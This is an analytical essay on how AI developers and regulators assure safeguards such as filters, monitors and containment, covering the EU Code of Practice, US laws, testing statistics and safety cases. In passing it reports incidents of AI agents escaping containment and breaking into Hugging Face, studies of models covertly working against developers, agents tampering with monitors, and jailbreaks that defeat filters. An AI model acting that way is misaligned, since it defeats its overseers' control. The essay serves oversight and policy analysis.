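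OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for the company's researchers, and publish its findings. The assessors can get unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires them. ITPro reported no results and said the reports were still to come.

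Apollo's question is close to the one about common causes, since it considers together misaligned behaviour and the chance of missing it. But none of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, is to test Control Room or the sandbox, which failed in both July and September. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the July incident, but that is not an outside test of the rebuilt system.

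The State of California has sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If there were 80 such incidents, the monitors' record should include every one they could have detected, and the September success would be one result among many.

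### A proposal for shared thresholds

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept a similar burden of proof. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safeguards improve.

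OpenAI has a commercial motive as well as a safety one for proposing limits on superintelligence. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals.

Starting with monitoring makes sense, because OpenAI relies on it most while a model's alignment is still uncertain. OpenAI would set the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. The choice of perplexity is less convincing, because it does not capture what a model gains by reasoning step by step, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. In July, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find and join the message board. A model could therefore have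 the same perplexity in a harmless setting and in a dangerous one.

Pachocki also accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

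## What current AI rules, frameworks and audits require

OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement open, but some AI rules already have a regulator behind them. The most detailed of these date from July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Five questions help to show how far a set of rules treats a credited safeguard as safety-critical:

- Must the developer name the safeguards on which its finding of acceptable risk depends?
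- Must it show what the risk would be without them?
- Does it need stronger evidence for the safeguards it relies on more?
- Who checks, apart from the developer?
- What must the developer record, and which changes reopen the finding?

### The European Code and the law behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Until a European standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves this purpose, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the European Commission found it adequate.

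Signing the Code is voluntary, but Latham & Watkins explain that a provider that doesn't sign must use other means to show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, that it complies with the Act. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

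*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of the Code, dated July 10, 2025. Zacherl was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter, which is meant for only about 5 to 15 companies. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU AI Act.

### Who sets the limit, and how large a margin

Each company that signs the Code writes a framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The company therefore chooses its own limit, whereas a nuclear plant designer must meet one set by the NRC.

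The company must also leave a safety margin, partly in case somebody circumvents or deactivates its safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin, but a developer could calculate one. For the invented AI company, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year with the filter working and 1 in 1,000 with the filter off and the reviewers still working. If attempts are spread evenly through the year, the average risk stays below the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the filter is off for no more than about 9% of the time, or 33 days a year.

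The company therefore has about a month to notice an outage, if nothing else goes wrong. Anthropic took eleven months to restore its filters on the feedback platforms, though that gap affected only one group of users.

A group of members of the European Parliament who worked on the legislation accused the Commission of allowing weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation into the final version, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

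### The Model Report

A company normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In it, the company justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, describes every safety mitigation and its limitations, and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The Code doesn't require the company to mark which safeguards the finding depends on, so a reader given a list of twenty might not be able to tell that one matters more than the other nineteen together. The conditions under which the finding would no longer hold are more useful for this. A company whose rating depends on a filter should write that the rating no longer holds if the filter is off for some users. AI Office staff could then ask how the company would know that the filter was off.

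The report must also describe the versions of the model in use and how their safeguards differ. It would have to include an unfiltered version for contractors, but a company that didn't know the filters were missing would leave this out.

The Code comes close to requiring a zero-credit test. The company has to compare the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model. Elicitation means using techniques such as extra training, better tools and more computing time to bring out everything a model can do. Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

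This comparison removes all the safeguards at once. The invented company would report 1 in 100 without safeguards and 1 in 100,000 with them, but these figures would not show that the service is unacceptable without the filter and barely acceptable without the reviewers. A real company may give even less information, because it can express its estimates in words, and a change from "critical" to "moderate" does not show how close the model is to the limit.

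### More reliance, more testing

An appendix to the Code comes closest to the principle behind safety integrity levels. It requires companies to test their safeguards with a breadth and depth appropriate to how much the finding of acceptable risk depends on them. To do this properly, a company has to work out how much the finding depends on each safeguard, which in practice means re-estimating the risk with each safeguard removed in turn. The Code does not require the company to publish the results.

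Unlike the process industry's standard, the Code has no scale for this principle. The invented company, which claims a factor of 100 for its filter, could decide under the Code that two weeks of red-team attacks were appropriate, while a competitor making the same claim spent three months. The AI Office could challenge either decision, but it would have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The company must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In principle, this covers Anthropic's misplaced traffic flag. However, the requirement is part of the rules for evaluating models, and evaluators usually work through an interface where the filters are either on or deliberately off, so they would have no particular reason to look at a contractor's login.

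The Code is much more specific about protecting model weights. Companies should keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and check at least every six months which people and software have access to them through an interface. A company that deviates from these measures needs an alternative that achieves the same objective. The Code does not include a comparable register of the routes by which requests reach a model, or a deadline for checking that the filters work on each route.

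### Outside evaluators and the AI Office

The Code also normally requires external evaluators to test each model. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company, which has to give them adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A company that found no qualified evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account.

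These evaluators test models and their safeguards. The Code does not require an outsider to review the whole argument that the risk is acceptable, or to confirm that the safeguards are running throughout the company. Someone inside the company must give its board or a similar body assurance that risk management is adequate, with help from external auditors where appropriate. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) provides a checklist for assigning this and other responsibilities, and relates them to practice in other safety-critical industries.

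The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, but the company doesn't need the Office to approve the report before the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. By contrast, a British offshore operator can't start operating until the regulator accepts its safety case.

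The AI Office therefore does most of its checking afterwards. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

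This work needs skilled people. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

### Changes that reopen the finding

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and the occurrence of a condition listed in the report. A gap in the filters could therefore require an update even if nobody had exploited it. If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

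For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must log what changed and why, and keep its description of the safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report covering the chain of events within five days of learning of the breach. Its analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed, can come later.

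These are good triggers for changes that somebody knows about. An accidental change to a setting would not set off any of them until somebody noticed it, and the six-monthly update would reveal it only if the company rechecked its safeguards instead of copying the previous description.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the fines for developers that violate their own framework at up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

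SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer applies safeguards, how it reviews whether they are adequate before deployment, and how it uses third parties to assess them. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. Developers that promise less can therefore comply more easily, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

Other states have followed with their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. In 2026 California also passed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. How much an audit increases confidence in a safeguard depends on what the auditor compares. Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its framework can find broken commitments, but not safeguards that the framework wrongly omits.

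### How two developers decide that safeguards are enough

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so its wording matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) as the versions in force in November 2025.

Under that version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group considers the model's capabilities, how they could lead to harm, and a report on how well the safeguards work. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so safeguards judged insufficient could later be judged sufficient because a competitor had released a riskier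 model. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Google DeepMind's version calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical level of capability for misuse. A governance body approves general release if the evidence suggests that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. A safety case is a better record than a rating alone, but the company still decides what is acceptable. The framework also has graded security levels for model weights, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. Like the Code, it is more exact about theft of the model than about misuse through normal access.

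### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

They also took the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion and combined these scores. A company that adopted all the best existing practices would score 54%:

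| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 54% is more informative because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it, whereas a low score against aviation standards could mean that the standards don't suit AI. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

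The highest score for risk analysis was lower than for any other area, and risk analysis matters most for credited safeguards. Ideally, according to the study, a company would derive two thresholds from a stated limit on risk. The first is a measurable sign of danger, such as how much a model helps novices in laboratory tests. The second is a measurable standard that the safeguards must meet once the model reaches that point. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk limit, and without one there is nothing to compare the result of a zero-credit test with.

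The study's criterion on "assurance processes" covers only processes that give positive evidence of safety if security and misuse safeguards are not enough by themselves, such as a safety case for the claim that a model is unlikely to attempt harm. A company could do well on this criterion without proving that its filters work. Stelling and colleagues treat checks that safeguards still work as a separate matter.

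The scores reflect whether companies have made written commitments, not how good those commitments are or whether companies keep them. The criteria also build on an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow his approach. Some of the frameworks have changed since the scoring, including Anthropic's, which it rewrote in February 2026.

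### Voluntary measures in Washington and London

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a one-page accord on controls for frontier AI. As the National Law Review describes it, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is not legally binding and contains no penalties.

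This is a sensible structure, and the external auditor should check whether the controls, monitoring and detection work. But the accord does not specify who counts as independent (OpenAI chose its own four assessors), what an auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

Two and a half weeks later, three US bodies published ten voluntary practices for AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. The three bodies were the NSA's security centre for advanced AI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Vanguard USA reports that, under these practices, operators should attack their own controls and monitors before relying on them, bring in external auditors, and plan how to shut agents down if a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it.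 Operators should also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches something it should not be able to.

Before restarting agents after an incident, operators following the new practices should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. This tests whether the safeguards cover the restarted agents as well as how strong they are. OpenAI's monitors were not running when it resumed its ExploitGym tests in July, and anyone following these practices would have had to ask about their absence.

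The practice for deciding whether to restart is the weakest. Senior leaders should be "satisfied" with the level of risk, but the practice does not specify what evidence they should ask for.

Britain has not gone further. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, and presents them as a possible basis for later technical standards. AISI writes that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It could not do so alone, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The government announced in October that it would consider stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers"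 in the plans (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The table compares the Code with one binding American law and the accord:

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Binding | None |
| Naming the safeguards relied on | Lists all safeguards, without marking the vital ones | Describes the developer's general approach | Not required |
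| Risk without safeguards | Required for all of them together | Not required | Not required |
| Stronger evidence for greater reliance | Required, but with no scale | Not required | Not required |
| Outside check | External evaluators; AI Office sees the full report | Developer explains its use of third parties | External auditor, with independence undefined |
| Record | Model Report, with set triggers for updates | Published framework | Audit reports to a board committee |

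### Flexible rules or prescribed levels

The National Law Review makes a reasonable case for flexible rules. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and rules that prescribe particular safeguards could soon be out of date. A duty to have effective controls and to let independent people test them should last longer. A precise target can also encourage companies to adjust their assumptions to meet it, as owners of process plants sometimes do with integrity levels.

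Flexible rules depend heavily on the people who check compliance. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a proposal under which the government would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from liability. He compares these organisations to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. He expects AI auditors to compete in the same way, by offering the minimum the government requires as quickly and cheaply as possible.

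Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors develop better tests. That loss seems acceptable for safeguards against catastrophes, especially as researchers can develop tests without certifying clients. But random assignment does not help if the government's minimum standard is too low or too vague for an auditor to fail any company.

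A rule can require a level of proof without prescribing the technology. The process industry's standard, for example, mostly leaves the choice of sensor or valve to the owner. A similar rule for AI could start from the zero-credit test. If removing a safeguard would raise the estimated risk above the developer's own limit, the developer would have to name that safeguard, list every route on which it should be running, test those routes after each change, and let an outsider try to defeat it.

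Such a rule would work even for companies that rate their risks in words. It would have caught Anthropic's traffic flag if the list of routes was complete, and it would still apply when a better safeguard replaced filters. A developer could avoid it by setting a very generous limit, so a regulator would also need some say over the limit. Setting different requirements for a claimed factor of 10 and a claimed factor of 100 would require failure rates that the regulator could check.

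## Whether AI safeguards can be assured well enough

The most direct way to check a claimed failure rate is to attack the safeguard many times and count the failures. If a safeguard fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it survives $n$ attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

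$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Failure rate to support | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 46 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A safeguard that only just meets its claim will usually fail this test. A filter that fails exactly 1 time in 100 has a 5% chance of blocking all 300 attempts, while one that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 74% chance. A company that wants to prove a factor of 100 therefore needs a filter that fails much less often than 1 time in 100.

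In the invented company's estimate, an attempt is everything one attacker tries, so 300 attempts means 300 separate attackers. If each needs a month, supporting a single claim of 1 in 100 takes 25 years of work.

The company also claims that its filter and its reviewers together stop all but 1 attempt in 1,000. Testing this on the whole service would take 3,000 attempts. The company could instead attack the filter 300 times and the reviewers 30 times and multiply the results. This would take about a tenth as many attempts, but it assumes that the filter and the reviewers fail independently.

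### The argument over aircraft software

Engineers had this dispute about aircraft computers in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

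Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts and found none that worked. One is to extrapolate from the debugging record, since a program fails less often as programmers remove its bugs. For six programs from an earlier experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by voting. The calculated reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, which no feasible experiment can show at such low failure rates.

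Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead somebody to believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand without one. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, more or less has to believe before the test that the system will reach a million.

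These results are less damaging to AI filters than they look, because a claim of 1 in 100 is very modest by aviation standards and 300 attackers is a large but not absurd number. Containment is much harder to assure, because one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer runs a million agent jobs a year and wants no more than a 1 in 100 chance that any of them escapes. The chance of escape for each job must then be no more than 1 in 100 million, and it would take 300 million jobs without an escape to support that figure.

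What tests can show depends on the system and the evidence available, so there is no fixed limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

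By 2011 faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the doubt is then about the test equipment. An AI developer can likewise use other models to run 30,000 automated attacks. If the program that grades them recognises only half of the successful ones, a test that records no successes supports a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. And if the automated attackers all use the same few tricks, running so many attacks adds very little evidence.

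### Attackers who learn and safeguards that change

The rule of $3/n$ assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody can measure it in one environment and convert the result to another. If 1% of real attackers use a method that always works and that no tester has tried, the filter could pass 30,000 tests and still fail 1 time in 100 in real use.

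The rule also assumes that $p$ stays the same. Butler and Finelli made this assumption for aircraft software and noted that testing would be even harder without it, since testers would have to estimate the failure rate at each point in time. Unlike petrol in a storage tank, attackers look for weaknesses, remember what worked and tell each other, so a filter's failure rate can go from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 on the day somebody publishes a jailbreak. Earlier tests cannot show when that will happen, however many are run.

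A developer can still estimate the effect from its own records. If a universal jailbreak turns up twice a year and the company takes a week to block it each time, the filter is open for about 4% of the year. That is already four times the claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, before counting any other failures. A regulator could check both inputs, how often jailbreaks appear and how long they last, far more easily than it could check the 1 in 100. (Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves would be missing from the record, so the true share is probably higher.)

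Updates also make safeguards harder to assure. Most models of software reliability assume that every repair works, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only a long run without failures afterwards seems to justify confidence in a repair. The imaginary developer in AISI's example updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A small update surely leaves much of the old evidence valid, so the developer should not have to restart its count of failure-free attempts every day, as a strict reading would require. But it is hard to say how much of the evidence remains valid. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and there is no obvious reason to expect one for trained models. Rerunning all the old attacks after each update takes little effort and is worth doing, though it mainly shows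 that old vulnerabilities have not returned.

### Guards that engineers can check

The different methods that Bloomfield and Rushby want for critical systems include changes to the design. If engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the design has to include something that compensates. Bloomfield and Rushby usually suggest a guard, a simple and strongly assured device that checks what the main component does while it is running. A reactor's protection system, for example, monitors a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and acts when they leave the safe range, so it does not need a detailed picture of the core.

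A guard is useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. Bloomfield and Rushby found no guards of this kind in the AI frameworks they examined. They found weak tests, such as red-teaming, and adjustments to the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

A weapons filter does not really meet the description of a guard, though it looks like one. The filter is itself a trained model, so its developer has to rely on the same kinds of test that gave so little confidence in the main model. Its check isn't simple either, because deciding whether a page of virology would help a particular reader make a weapon takes a lot of knowledge.

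Containment suits the idea better because engineers can read and thoroughly test all of the software that enforces it. Ordinary software can block every outgoing connection or, like OpenAI's Control Room, check whether a job has permission to run. Engineers still have to do the reading and testing, and OpenAI's second escape began with a network configuration error.

Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments that a failure is impossible over arguments that it is unlikely. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because the core does not contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger reason than a calculation that a dangerous core would probably not melt into the wrong shape. By the same reasoning, a test machine with no physical connection to the internet is better than a connected one with a good monitor, and an inability argument is better than any filter as long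 as it is still true.

Where no strong safeguard exists, developers add more weak layers. The benefit is hard to measure, partly because even programs from completely separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and both of a company's filters stop all of them. The other 10% are hard, and each filter misses 1 in 10 of those, independently of the other. Each filter then fails 1 time in 100 overall, and multiplying those rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The real rate is 1 in 1,000, even though both filters were built without mistakes.

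### Doubts that somebody has to answer

Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters, which are recorded doubts about any part of the argument, to keep an assurance case from becoming mere persuasion. For example, one defeater for the claim that a filter runs on every route to the model is that an internal setting might switch the filter off for some users. The developer can refute the doubt with evidence, such as a test message sent down every route. If it can't, it must change the claim or the system, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. A finished case has no unanswered defeaters, and it keeps the answered ones so that later reviewers can check whether their own doubts have been addressed.

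Bloomfield and Rushby are equally suspicious of evidence. Suppose a red team reports that all 300 of its attempts failed. To get from that measurement to the useful claim, that novices with bad intentions will nearly always fail, evaluators need a theory of how testers compare with attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI evaluation lacks such theories. They would also ask whether the evidence fits the opposite claim, since a red team's attempts could all fail because the filter is strong or because the red team is weak.

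If Anthropic had used defeaters in February 2026, somebody might have written down the doubt about internal settings, but it's also possible that nobody would have thought of it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expect developers to have blind spots about their own systems and recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

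Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case can support. They took a small part of a published template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They got this figure both by adding the doubts, since a total of 5% allows about 0.7% for each component, and by multiplying the confidences, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95.

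If a developer is 95% confident in each of the seven components, multiplying those confidences gives only about 70% confidence in the overall claim, and adding the doubts gives 65%. A case with 50 components would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues thought that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future. A case that relies on safeguards has to make several such judgements, because it has to predict what attackers will do.

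They caution that the result applies to components that are independent and must all hold. Two separate arguments for the same claim would help. If a developer has 80% confidence in each, and the doubts about them are unrelated, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. For AI filters the doubts are often related, since a red team and a bug bounty could both miss a route that nobody has listed. A developer can also make a weaker claim, for example that harm above a stated size has no more than a stated probability, and be more confident in it.

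Barrett and colleagues got their percentages by having language models play the part of a panel of experts. Others can repeat this more easily than they can reconvene a human panel, but that doesn't make the percentages accurate, and models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake. The team found credible figures hard to get, and thought the attempt was worthwhile mainly because it improves the safety case.

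Some of the missing evidence could come from earlier in a system's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI safety cases concentrate too much on the moment of deployment, when the developer reports that it cannot find a problem. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds into them are one step among many. For a filter, such evidence would include how the developer chose the training examples, who can change the settings, and what happened after each change, and collecting it would not require 300 attackers. Feakins and colleagues think this evidence would also help prevent the empty paperwork that Haddon-Cave condemned.

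Evidence about good methods has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. No developer has a known clean record over anything close to ten generations of AI safeguards.

### When the whole argument may be wrong

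A safety case can include every doubt that people have thought of and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this can matter when the estimated risk is tiny. A risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Call this $r$. If the argument has a probability $q$ of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a probability $s$ in that case, the overall probability is

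$$P = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

This is the same kind of average as the one for a doubtful filter. Suppose $r$ is one in a billion, and $q$ and $s$ are both one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations. For a weapons filter, the theory might be that a novice needs many answers from the AI, and the risk model would include the list of routes and the number of attackers. Audits found errors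 in around 88% of spreadsheets in real use, which is a concern for a company that keeps its main assumption in a spreadsheet.

Ord and colleagues agree that an unknown flaw could, in general, just as well mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. But if a report claims a risk of one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. A second, independent argument for the estimate reduces the problem but cannot remove it.

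The formula matters much less for larger risks. If a report estimates a 10% risk, a small chance of a flaw barely changes the total. This limit is relevant to AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. So the formula counts most against a developer's claim that its safeguards make the risk very low, and little against an outsider's estimate of several per cent.

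Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineering colleagues who consider such probabilities a waste of effort for design faults and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who recommends better practices instead must still argue that those practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert figures, because doing nothing is also a choice. Both replies seem right, but they justify only using rough numbers, not trusting them to several decimal places.

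### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from an animal-disease research laboratory it planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads easily among cattle and pigs. The assessment implied a 70% probability that the virus would escape and start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. That figure came from just two scenarios, in which the virus left on a contaminated object or with a worker without respiratory protection.

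Two years later the department published a new assessment. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) confirms that it put the probability of an accidental release over 50 years at 0.11%, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. This is about 640 times lower than the earlier figure. The fall is more striking because the two figures measure slightly different things. The 2012 figure covers 142 kinds of event and counts any release, whether or not an animal catches the disease, so one would expect it to be larger.

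Supporters credited the fall in the estimated risk to changes in the laboratory's design, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). The National Research Council, which reviewed the new assessment for Congress, thought that the design was sound and that improvements to it "may explain some" of the fall. It attributed much of the rest to questionable assumptions. On at least one route, the analysts had assumed, with little justification, that staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. They had also treated all events as independent and used optimistic values that they described as conservative.

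Small biases of this kind multiply, so if three factors in a chain are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is more than the difference between the two assessments. The National Research Council could not work out how far the estimate was off, because the assessment did not include an adequate test of what would happen if its assumptions changed.

The review also found errors in the other direction. The analysts had exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because they ignored how strong the building would be. They had concluded that natural hazards were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than the laboratory's own operations. That implies a chance of only about 0.005% that any mistake by the staff would cause a release in 50 years, whereas in 2010 human error had been the most likely cause.

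The assessment credited some safeguards that did not exist yet. Its estimates of how far an outbreak would spread relied on plans for detection and response that government departments expected to have by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open. The National Research Council found no sign that some of the necessary capabilities were on the way, and warned that the consequences of a release would be substantially worse without them.

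The formula of Ord and colleagues shows what a careful reader could make of all this. Suppose the reader gives the new assessment a 90% chance of being right and otherwise goes back to the old one:

$$0.9 \times 0.0011 + 0.1 \times 0.7 \approx 0.07$$

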